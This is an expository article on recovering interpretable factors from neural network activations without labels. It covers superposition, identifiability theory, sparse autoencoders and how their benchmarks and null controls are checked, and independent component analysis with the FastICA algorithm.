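# Recovering Interpretable Factors from Neural Network Activations Without Labels

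## Neural network activations as mixtures of hidden factors

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Much of this work is difficult because the numbers inside the network aren't labeled with what they represent. When a language model processes a text, it holds at each layer, for each token (a word or a piece of a word), a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers called an activation. Many researchers suspect that an activation is a sum of simpler ingredients, such as one for "this text is in French" and another for "this token sits inside a quotation". They want to find these ingredients from the activations alone, without a list of what to look for. Signal processing has an older version of the problem, in which several microphones record several speakers at once and an engineer wants to recover each voice separately. Engineers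 call the hidden ingredients sources, though statisticians more often call them factors.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. Leaving aside normalisation, the vector at a given layer therefore equals the token's starting embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The residual stream is a sum by construction, but a single block's output may itself combine many factors.

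A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector, sometimes corresponds to one hidden factor. More often, in language models, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it is strongly active on several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

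The coordinates of an activation vector often don't match meaningful properties, partly because some activation spaces have no special axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings as an example. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that act on the embeddings are multiplied by M⁻¹, the model computes exactly what it did before, although every coordinate now holds something different. The paper puts the residual stream in the same class. The inner layer of an MLP does have special axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, but even there meaningful properties often fail to line up with neurons.

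### The mixture model

If directions matter and axes do not, the simplest model of an activation is

x = As

Here x is the activation, a column of d numbers, and s is a column of k numbers, the values of the factors on this token. A is the mixing matrix, with d rows and k columns. Column j of A is factor j's direction, so x is s₁ times the first column plus s₂ times the second, and so on. The factor values change from token to token, while A stays fixed. The activation is a linear function of the factor values, but a factor's value, such as whether the text is in French, can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text. A factor is interpretable if a person can explain what its value tracks.

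The model is an approximation. Barez and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions, but also a growing number of counterexamples, including features spread across several interacting subspaces.

If k ≤ d and the columns of A are linearly independent, anyone who knows A can compute s exactly with a linear map. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks often have more factors than dimensions, so the factors' directions cannot all be orthogonal. They call this superposition. The smallest case has two nonnegative factors in one dimension: x = s₁ − s₂. When only one factor is active, the sign of x shows which one, and the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both: ReLU(x) = s₁ and ReLU(−x) = s₂. When both are active, they partly cancel and the recovered values are wrong, so the scheme is useful only if the factors are rarely active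 together.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this two-factor case. As the factors become rarer, the share of their variance that a ReLU readout misses goes to zero, whereas every linear readout misses at least half. Elhage and colleagues observed the effect in small networks trained to store five factors of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the factors were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each factor was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

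That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with it but do not prove it, because they can also have other causes. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of orthogonal directions away from the axes is enough to produce them, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are no more factors than neurons.

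### What is missing without labels

A researcher who works without labels has little besides the activations. In *ICA Lens*, for example, Liu and Han (2026) recorded the residual stream of three language models at a million token positions per layer. Each layer gives a table with a million rows and d columns, and no column records whether the text was French. Without labels, the researcher cannot train a classifier on examples marked "French" or "not French". Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" to obtain a gender direction is also ruled out, because choosing words by gender is a form of labeling. The researcher may still use the order of the tokens and, once a method has produced a component (its estimate of a factor), look up the texts on which the component is active.

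Both A and s are then unknown, and a small example shows how serious this problem is. Elhage and colleagues remark that *cat* and *car* seem to be proper features, while *cat + car* and *cat − car* seem to be mixtures of features. Suppose the factors *cat* and *car* have the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). The same activations can also be described by the factors *sum* (cat plus car) and *difference* (cat minus car), with directions (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5).

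| Activation x | *cat*, *car* | *sum*, *difference* |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (2, 4) | 0, 2 | 2, −2 |
| (7, 5) | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |

In the last row, 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (7, 5), and 4 × (1.5, 1.5) + 2 × (0.5, −0.5) = (7, 5). The two accounts agree on every possible activation, so collecting more data would not help choose between them. More generally, for any invertible matrix T, x = As = (AT⁻¹)(Ts), so the pair (AT⁻¹, Ts) fits exactly as well as (A, s). This is the same algebra as the swap of M and M⁻¹ in the embeddings.

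### What covariance settles and what it leaves open

An analyst might try to use the statistics of the activations to choose between these accounts. The first statistic to try is the covariance, which measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together. It is the average, over the data, of the product of the two coordinates' deviations from their means. The covariances of d coordinates form a d × d matrix.

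Suppose that *cat* and *car* are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The covariance matrix of x is then AAᵀ, which here has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the first direction is (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with variance 1. Neither is the direction of *cat* or *car*. The projection of the data onto the first is 3(cat + car)/√2 and onto the second is (cat − car)/√2, so PCA returns two mixtures of *cat* and *car*. PCA cannot recover both factors' directions because the directions it finds are always orthogonal, and those of *cat* and *car* are not.

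Whitening also divides each principal component by its standard deviation, in this case 3 and 1. The new coordinates, z, are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Rotating z by 45 degrees recovers *cat* and *car* exactly, up to their order. However, the covariance can't determine this angle, because for any rotation Q, the covariance of Qz is QQᵀ, which is again the identity matrix.

In d dimensions, a square mixing matrix has d² entries, but a covariance matrix has only d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries because it is symmetric. The remaining d(d − 1)/2 numbers describe the unknown rotation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Whitening activations of that size leaves 130,816 numbers undetermined.

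If the factors are Gaussian, we cannot recover the rotation that remains after whitening, because the mean and covariance describe a Gaussian distribution completely and whitened data has no further structure to determine the angle.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, apart from unimportant differences such as the order of the factors. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a general way to work out what is identifiable under a given set of assumptions. They are motivated by the practical problem that the same method can return quite different components when run twice on the same data from different random starting points. A researcher who then edits what seems to be the same component in both runs makes two different changes to the network.

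In this framework, a model consists of a distribution of the factors and a rule for mixing them, and the analyst makes separate assumptions about each. Suppose the factors are changed, for example by replacing *cat* and *car* with their sum and difference. No amount of data can rule out this change if the new factors still satisfy the assumptions about factors and some permitted mixing rule turns them into the same activations as before. The central theorem states that the remaining ambiguities are exactly the changes that both the factor assumptions and the mixing assumptions permit. If all of these changes are harmless, the factors are identifiable.

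If mixing is noise-free, as in x = As, the theorem requires it to be one-to-one, meaning that no two permitted settings of the factors give the same activation. The theorem also covers some kinds of noisy mixing, such as a one-to-one rule followed by Gaussian noise, where different settings can produce the same activation. In both cases, the analyst must have effectively unlimited data, and the true model must be among those that the assumptions permit. Squires and Ravikumar list the case where the true model is not among them as an open problem, and this is probably the usual case for language models.

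Each added assumption shrinks the intersection. If the mixing is linear and one-to-one and nothing is assumed about the factors, the intersection contains every invertible matrix T. If the factors must also be statistically independent, each with variance 1, then the covariance of the changed factors, TTᵀ, must be the identity, so T can only be a rotation or reflection. Whitening could not remove this ambiguity, and independence alone doesn't either, because independent Gaussian factors stay independent under every rotation. Assuming also that at most one factor is Gaussian leaves only reordering and sign flips. Squires and Ravikumar state that only reordering remains, but sign flips are also possible because −*cat* is just as independent as *cat* and has the same variance.

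A source prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about the factors' distribution or time course. Work on language models has relied mainly on three: non-Gaussianity, sparsity and temporal structure. A sum of independent factors tends to be closer to Gaussian than the factors themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are candidates for unmixed factors. Sparsity means that most factors are zero on any given token. Temporal structure means that factors follow different patterns along the text, such as a topic that lasts for pages and a comma that takes up one token, and mixing blurs these differences.

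In the table above, the first account has one active factor for the activation (2, 1) and the rival has two, and the same holds for (2, 4). A sparsity prior therefore favours *cat* and *car*. But if cats and cars always appeared together in equal amounts, *difference* would always be zero, and the same prior would favour the rival. A prior selects an answer whether or not the prior is true of the network.

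The most widely used tool for applying the sparsity prior is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry in the list. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild activations accurately from few nonzero entries. In terms of x = As, the decoder's directions are an estimate of A and the list is an estimate of s. The list is usually longer than the activation, so the SAE can represent more factors than the activation has dimensions, as superposition requires.

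### Identifiable, readable and used

Identifiability is a claim about data and assumptions. People also want a factor to be readable, meaning that a person can say what it means, and used, meaning that the network's later computation depends on it. These two properties are easy to confuse with identifiability. Barez and colleagues include both in their definition of a feature. It is better to judge methods on each of the three properties separately, because a factor can have any one without the others.

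A factor can be identifiable even if people cannot interpret it. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, has discovered a chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand. A method might recover that structure perfectly without anyone being able to interpret it. Shi and colleagues stress that a network may not use a feature even if the feature can be described well in words. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score on these evaluations is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered any factors.

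Showing that a model uses a component requires intervening on it. Cunningham and colleagues found a component that is easy to interpret because it is active mostly on apostrophes. When they subtracted it from the residual stream, the prediction for the token "s" fell the most, as one would expect if the model relies on the component to complete words like "let's".

Even a successful intervention does not show that the component is a single factor rather than a mixture. Pushing an activation along the *sum* direction raises the values of both *cat* and *car*, which produces whatever effects each has on the output. Similarly, Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, other unidentified structures may also contribute to refusal.

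## How recovered factors are checked when there are no labels

Nobody has a list of a language model's true factors, so researchers can't check recovered components against one. Instead, they test a method on artificial data whose factors they chose themselves, or they check whether components from a real model have properties that a true factor ought to have, such as appearing again when the method is rerun or having a meaning that a person can describe.

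### Planted factors and the mean correlation coefficient

For a synthetic test, a researcher chooses a mixing matrix A, draws factor values s at random and computes x = As. The method receives only x. Afterwards the researcher compares its components with the planted factors, usually by means of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Suppose there are two factors and two components, with these correlations across the data:

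| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Factor 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The order of the components is arbitrary, so both pairings are possible. Pairing factor 1 with component 1 and factor 2 with component 2 gives an average of (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8. The opposite pairing gives (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. The MCC is the average for the best pairing, so it is 0.8. The components' signs are also arbitrary, so researchers use the absolute values of the correlations. With thousands of factors, there are too many pairings to try one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

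Papers use the name for different quantities. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compares directions instead of values, replacing correlation with cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matches each factor with its best component, even if another factor already has that component. If the 0.2 in the table were 0.8, this version would match both factors with component 1 and return 0.85, while one-to-one matching would still return 0.8.

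A synthetic test can expose failures that are invisible on real activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 factors active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on the resulting activations, each with the correct number of components and the correct sparsity. When all factors were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of components active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes that number only on average over a batch, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its components.

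Korznikov and colleagues then made some factors much rarer than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Anyone can measure explained variance without labels, but in this experiment it was a very poor indicator of how many factors an SAE had recovered.

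A high MCC shows that a method works on data built to fit a particular model. In the experiment above, for example, the factors were independent, but real ones may not be. An MCC computed from directions also does not measure whether each component is active at the right times. Chanin therefore adds a second score, F1, which falls when a component is active without its factor or inactive when its factor is present. As SAEs activate more components per input, the MCC stays high while F1 eventually drops for most designs. Chance also produces some similarity. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given factor has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35 with it.

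### Agreement between random seeds

Most fitting methods start from random numbers set by a seed. A researcher can fit the same activations twice with different seeds, match the two sets of components as for the MCC, and report the average similarity. This check needs neither labels nor planted factors, so it works on real models. The two runs should agree if the assumptions identify the factors, there is enough data, and the fitting succeeds. SAEs often fall well short of this agreement. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of components reappeared across seeds.

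Agreement does not show that the components are correct. PCA returns the same components every time, but in the *cat* and *car* example they were two mixtures. Two runs might also disagree and both be right, for example if a model has 16,000 factors, an SAE has room for 4,000, and each run recovers a different set. Still, comparing seeds reveals one failure that several of the tests below miss. Components that stay close to their random starting directions will not agree across seeds, because those directions differ for each seed.

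### Labeling from top examples

A person can find out what a component means by reading the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Liu and Han labeled components from independent component analysis (ICA) this way. An SAE can have tens of thousands of components, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to write the descriptions.

In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 texts on which a component is most active and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A separate copy is then given the description and 100 new texts. The component is active on 50 of them, at various strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which are chosen at random. The copy predicts which texts activate the component. The score is the fraction it gets right, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

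A high score means that a short description predicts when the component is active, but the description may still be too broad. A component that is active only on the word "goalkeeper" could pass with the label "sport" if few of the random texts used as negatives are about sport. The score also does not depend on the component's direction in activation space. When Chanin shuffled the directions among the components of a trained SAE, so that each component added the wrong vector to the reconstruction, the labeling score stayed at 0.790.

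### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two of its tests, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), use texts that people have sorted into classes. The tests use these class labels only to judge components that are already fixed, so a method evaluated this way can still count as unsupervised.

Suppose a researcher has news articles sorted into world, sport, business and science. To run sparse probing for sport, the researcher records how active each component is on each article and compares its average on sport articles with its average on the rest. The k components with the largest differences become the inputs to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each. The score is the classifier's accuracy on articles not used in training. With k = 1, the classifier applies a threshold to one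 component. If the component exceeds the threshold on 90 of 100 sport articles and on 10 of 100 others, the accuracy is 0.9.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a classifier, or probe, for each topic. Suppose there are four topics, including sport. The researcher finds the N components whose removal most reduces the sport probe's accuracy, sets them to zero and tests all four probes again. If the sport probe's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.70, a loss of 0.25, while the other three lose 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02, or 0.03 on average, the score for sport is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22. The researcher repeats this for each topic and averages the scores. SAEBench's default classes are professions, but the calculation is the same.

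A good sparse probing score shows that a few components carry most of the information about a topic, but not that the network uses them. Some of the success may also be luck. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of components, some will line up with almost any topic by chance. A poor score is not conclusive either, because a human category may not correspond to a single factor. In Chanin's example, a model might represent "is the letter L" as two factors, one for uppercase and one for lowercase.

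TPP adds an intervention, and a high score shows that the researcher can make the probe for one class less accurate without much effect on the probes for other classes. The researcher trained these probes, and the model's own predictions might not change at all. RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, measures changes in the model's predictions. It replaces some component values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still predicting that people there speak French.

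### Random directions and shuffled text

Whether 0.75 is a good score depends on what components with no learned structure would get. A null control measures that baseline by removing the learned structure and running the same test.

Korznikov and colleagues built controls for SAEs by fixing part of the network at random values and training the rest. In one control, the decoder's directions stayed random and only the encoder was trained. With 225 components active per token, this control scored 0.70 on sparse probing with k = 1, the same as a fully trained SAE. A looser control let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. It scored 0.88 on automated labeling, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE.

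The looser control is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 with a factor orthogonal to that starting point, far more than chance would produce. Fully fixed directions did clearly worse than trained ones on some measures. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72–0.74. Even so, random directions could match trained ones on sparse probing, which is worrying for that measure.

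The encoder could still learn in both controls. Chanin also randomised the encoder and kept only a threshold, chosen so that the usual number of components was active. The table compares this random SAE with the trained SAE and with the SAE whose directions Chanin shuffled.

| Test | Trained | Directions shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
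| Automated labeling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

All four tests separate the trained SAE from the fully random one. But the random SAE scores far above the chance level of 0.5 on sparse probing, so the gap between a method and its random control is more informative than the raw score. Shuffling the directions has no effect on sparse probing or labeling, because both use only the components' values, but it sharply lowers scores on TPP and RAVEL, which also depend on the directions.

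Shuffling the tokens within each document is a control for structure that depends on word order. The researcher runs the model on the shuffled text and fits the method again. Components for individual words should remain, while components for grammar or for the course of an argument should mostly disappear. If the method finds just as many apparent topics or phrases in shuffled text, those topics or phrases probably come from word frequencies. This control is especially relevant to methods with a temporal prior, since shuffling destroys the patterns over time that they are meant to exploit.

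### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing from text. If its components get the same scores as those of a trained network, the scores cannot be evidence of anything that training put there. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

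- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word has a different vector every time it occurs

For each version, TopK SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens at several layers. Each SAE had 64 times as many components as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 components sampled from each SAE. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and classified whether the component was active on those tokens. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so random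 guessing would score 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noise embeddings stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did noticeably worse than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. The overlap therefore seems to grow with model size, which matters because people most want to interpret large models.

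The trained and randomised models had different components. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the published examples include one component active on "trainers", one on "papers" and one on "Fest". Such components are easy to describe and score well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each component's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models and stayed lower in randomised ones. Only the trained model had components active on many different tokens that still matched their descriptions well.

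The mixture model suggests one reason why an untrained network has readable components. If the token embeddings are already a mixture, x = As, of factors that correspond to words, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WA)s, which has the same factors and a new mixing matrix. A method could then recover real factors from an untrained network, but they would be properties of the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. In either case, a high labeling score is evidence that components are readable, but arguing that the network learned them requires a clear advantage over a randomised copy of the same network.

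### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Chanin audited six of the tests in SAEBench: sparse probing, TPP, automated labeling, RAVEL, sae-probes and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Sae-probes is sparse probing on 113 classification tasks instead of 5. For SCR, a researcher trains a probe on data in which, say, every doctor is a man, then removes the components most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

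Chanin first ran every test five times on the same SAE with different seeds, so that any spread in the results was noise. For sae-probes at k = 5, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.008 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with 50 components removed, they must differ by at least 0.083, which is close to the average score of 0.094. With 10 components removed, the standard deviation was 39% of the average.

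The next check compared scores over the course of training, assuming that a score should not get worse as an SAE learns. TPP scores fell during training for every SAE in the audit when the test removed 50 or more components. SCR scores fell for two of four SAEs even at the usual setting of 10 components.

To audit the metrics, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 planted factors and tested whether better scores went with a higher MCC. The audit could not include labeling and RAVEL because they need a real language model. For single factors, the rank correlation with the MCC was 0.70 for sparse probing at k = 1 and −0.03 for TPP at 10 components. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 at 10 components and −0.64 at 500. Even at 10 components, a perfect SAE built from the true factors got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

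Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR, and rates sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Even the better tests have trouble detecting small differences between SAEs. Ordinary sparse probing scores at k = 16 were above 0.99 for nearly all the synthetic SAEs, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In a comparison of four variants of one SAE design on a real model, only 7 of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds.

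The case against TPP seems strong because TPP fails three different checks. The correlations with the MCC are weaker evidence than the other two checks, since they come from a synthetic benchmark that Chanin helped create, and some of them changed a lot when the synthetic data changed. Chanin trained SAEs on real activations from only one language model, Gemma 2 2B, and the audit did not cover ICA. Still, TPP's failures mean that Liu and Han's report of ICA beating public SAEs on TPP needs support from other tests.

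### Finding a concept and controlling it

Sparse probing considers one concept at a time, so it can miss a component that also affects other concepts. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences and labeled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could control how often two labels occurred together, for example by adding positive sentences about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and compared them with probes trained on the labels.

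The probes had a much higher MCC than the SAEs unless the two concepts almost always occurred together. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues separated two properties that the MCC combines. Disentanglement is high if each component is informative about only one concept, and completeness is high if each concept depends on only one component. The SAEs had high disentanglement but low completeness. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about 10 components, so even the best single component captured only part of it.

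High disentanglement suggests that changing a component should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by taking the component most correlated with each concept, setting it to five times its highest normal value, and measuring every concept at the model's last layer. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. For a standard SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the average ratio was 0.25, so the side effects totaled about four times the intended effect. The highest ratio for Pythia-70M was 0.84, from a TopK SAE.

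These ratios somewhat overstate the side effects because they use the total across every value of the other three concepts, and each individual side effect is smaller. Five times the normal maximum is also a harsh intervention. In addition, the component that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output.

Each component affected several concepts by itself, even though the correlations had linked it to only one. When Mueller and colleagues changed two components at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects did not come from components interfering with each other.

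## Non-Gaussianity and linear independent component analysis

Whitening leaves an unknown rotation, which independent component analysis (ICA) looks for using statistics beyond the covariance. Two fair coins show why this can work. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and rotate them by 45 degrees to get y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Both pairs have zero covariance, so covariance cannot distinguish them. But y₁ and y₂ are dependent, because y₂ is zero when the coins agree and y₁ is zero when they differ, so if one is nonzero, the other must be zero. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, use this four-point pattern as an example of variables that are uncorrelated but dependent.

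Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. For the coins, only rotations that recover s₁ and s₂, perhaps in a different order or with different signs, make the components independent.

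### Comon's theorem

Comon's result concerns the mixture x = As under these conditions:

- the mixing is linear and one-to-one
- the factors are mutually independent, and none is constant
- at most one factor is Gaussian

Any invertible linear map that makes the outputs independent then recovers the factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) proves a version in which the outputs only have to be pairwise independent, although the factors must be mutually independent.

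The proof depends on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant.

After whitening, the outputs are a rotation or reflection of the factors (each scaled to variance 1). Suppose the outputs are independent but are not just the factors reordered with some signs flipped. Then some factor has a nonzero weight in two outputs. The weight vectors of those two outputs are at right angles, so if we multiply the two weights for each factor, the products add to zero. This factor's product is nonzero, so another factor's product must be nonzero too, which means that a second factor also has nonzero weights in both outputs. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, both factors are Gaussian, which contradicts the third condition.

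Gaussians are the exception because of a cancellation. The log characteristic function of a variable, ψ, completely describes its distribution, and when independent variables are added, their log characteristic functions add too. For two factors rotated by 45 degrees, the joint function of the outputs at (a, b) is ψ₁(a + b) + ψ₂(a − b), leaving out a factor of √2. If the outputs are independent, this must equal a function of a plus a function of b. For two Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, each ψ(t) is the same multiple of t², and the cross terms cancel because (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b². Fourth powers leave a cross term, since (a + b)⁴ + (a − b)⁴ = 2a⁴ + 12a²b² + 2b⁴. As Pavan and Miranda explain, only polynomials can split in this way, and only Gaussians and constants have polynomial log characteristic functions.

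The independence condition is also hard to relax. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces it with pairwise mean independence, a weaker condition under which non-Gaussian factors are no longer guaranteed to be identifiable.

### Excess kurtosis at each angle

The theorem guarantees that only the right rotation works, but an analyst still has to find it. Mixing usually brings factors closer to Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests, so one can look for the projections furthest from Gaussian.

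A simple measure of this is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E is the average over the data. It is zero for a Gaussian. It is positive for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally large, which statisticians call super-Gaussian, and negative for a flat distribution with short tails, which they call sub-Gaussian.

The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their contributions, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its contribution by a⁴. (For this rule, a variable's contribution is E[y⁴] − 3E[y²]², which equals κ when the variance is 1.) So for two whitened factors, the projection at angle θ, y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, has

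κ(y) = κ₁ cos⁴θ + κ₂ sin⁴θ

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and an excess kurtosis of 3. With two Laplace factors, the projection's excess kurtosis is 3 at 0 and 90 degrees, where the projection equals one of the factors. At 45 degrees, the fourth power of each factor's weight is 1/4, so the excess kurtosis is 1.5. An analyst can find the factors by rotating the projection through all angles and looking for the angles where excess kurtosis peaks.

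Two uniform factors each have an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and their 45-degree mixture has −0.6. Here the factors are at the lowest points of the kurtosis curve, so the analyst should maximise the absolute value of excess kurtosis. This also works for one Laplace and one uniform factor, although their mixture at about 51.5 degrees has zero excess kurtosis without being Gaussian.

With two Gaussian factors, κ is zero at every angle, so the search cannot identify either factor. With one Gaussian and one Laplace factor, the curve is 3 cos⁴θ, which still peaks at the Laplace factor. The Gaussian factor must then lie at right angles to it, which is why the theorem can allow one Gaussian factor but not two.

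### Measuring distance from a Gaussian

Since kurtosis involves fourth powers, a few extreme values can determine it. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend slower-growing functions such as G(y) = log cosh y, which is close to y²/2 for small y and grows only in proportion to |y| for large y. The function that an ICA algorithm maximises is called its contrast, and theirs is the squared distance from the Gaussian value:

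J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

where ν is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The next table shows why the square matters. Each row is for two independent factors of the same kind with variance 1.

| Factors | κ, true axis | κ, 45° | Mean log cosh, true axis | Mean log cosh, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3 | 1.5 | 0.338 | 0.354 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.401 | 0.385 |

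The mean of log cosh is lower for a heavy-tailed variable than for a Gaussian of the same variance. Maximising the mean would therefore choose the 45-degree mixture of two Laplace factors, which is the direction farthest from both. The difference between the mean and its Gaussian value of 0.375 is largest at the true axis for both Laplace and uniform factors. Liu and Han write their objective as maximising the mean, which is wrong for heavy-tailed factors if taken literally. This should not have affected their results, because the algorithm they used, FastICA, can converge to either a minimum or a maximum of the mean.

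This contrast approximates negentropy, which is how far a variable's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, the highest entropy possible for that variance. If the components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, their mutual information, a measure of the total dependence among them, equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Making the components less Gaussian in total is therefore the same as making them less dependent.

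### FastICA step by step

FastICA is a widely used algorithm for finding the rotation.

1. **Centring.** Subtract the mean activation from every activation.
2. **Whitening.** Compute the eigenvectors V and eigenvalues D of the covariance matrix, and set z = V D^(−1/2) Vᵀx. The remaining mixing matrix is orthogonal. The analyst can also drop directions with very small eigenvalues at this point, which often reduces noise.
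3. **Fixed-point update.** Start with a random unit vector w and replace it with w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where g is the derivative of G. For log cosh, g is tanh. Then divide the result by its length.
4. **Orthogonalisation.** Keep the vectors for different components at right angles, since otherwise several could converge to the same factor. One option is to find the components one at a time and subtract from each new vector its projections onto the finished ones. The other is to update all the vectors together, as the rows of a matrix W, and replace W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W after each update, which treats every component equally.
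5. **Stopping.** Compare each vector with its previous value. If their dot product is close to 1 or −1, the direction has settled and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

At a maximum or minimum of E[G(wᵀz)] over unit vectors w, E[z g(wᵀz)] is a scalar multiple of w. The update comes from an approximate form of Newton's method and reaches such a point quickly.

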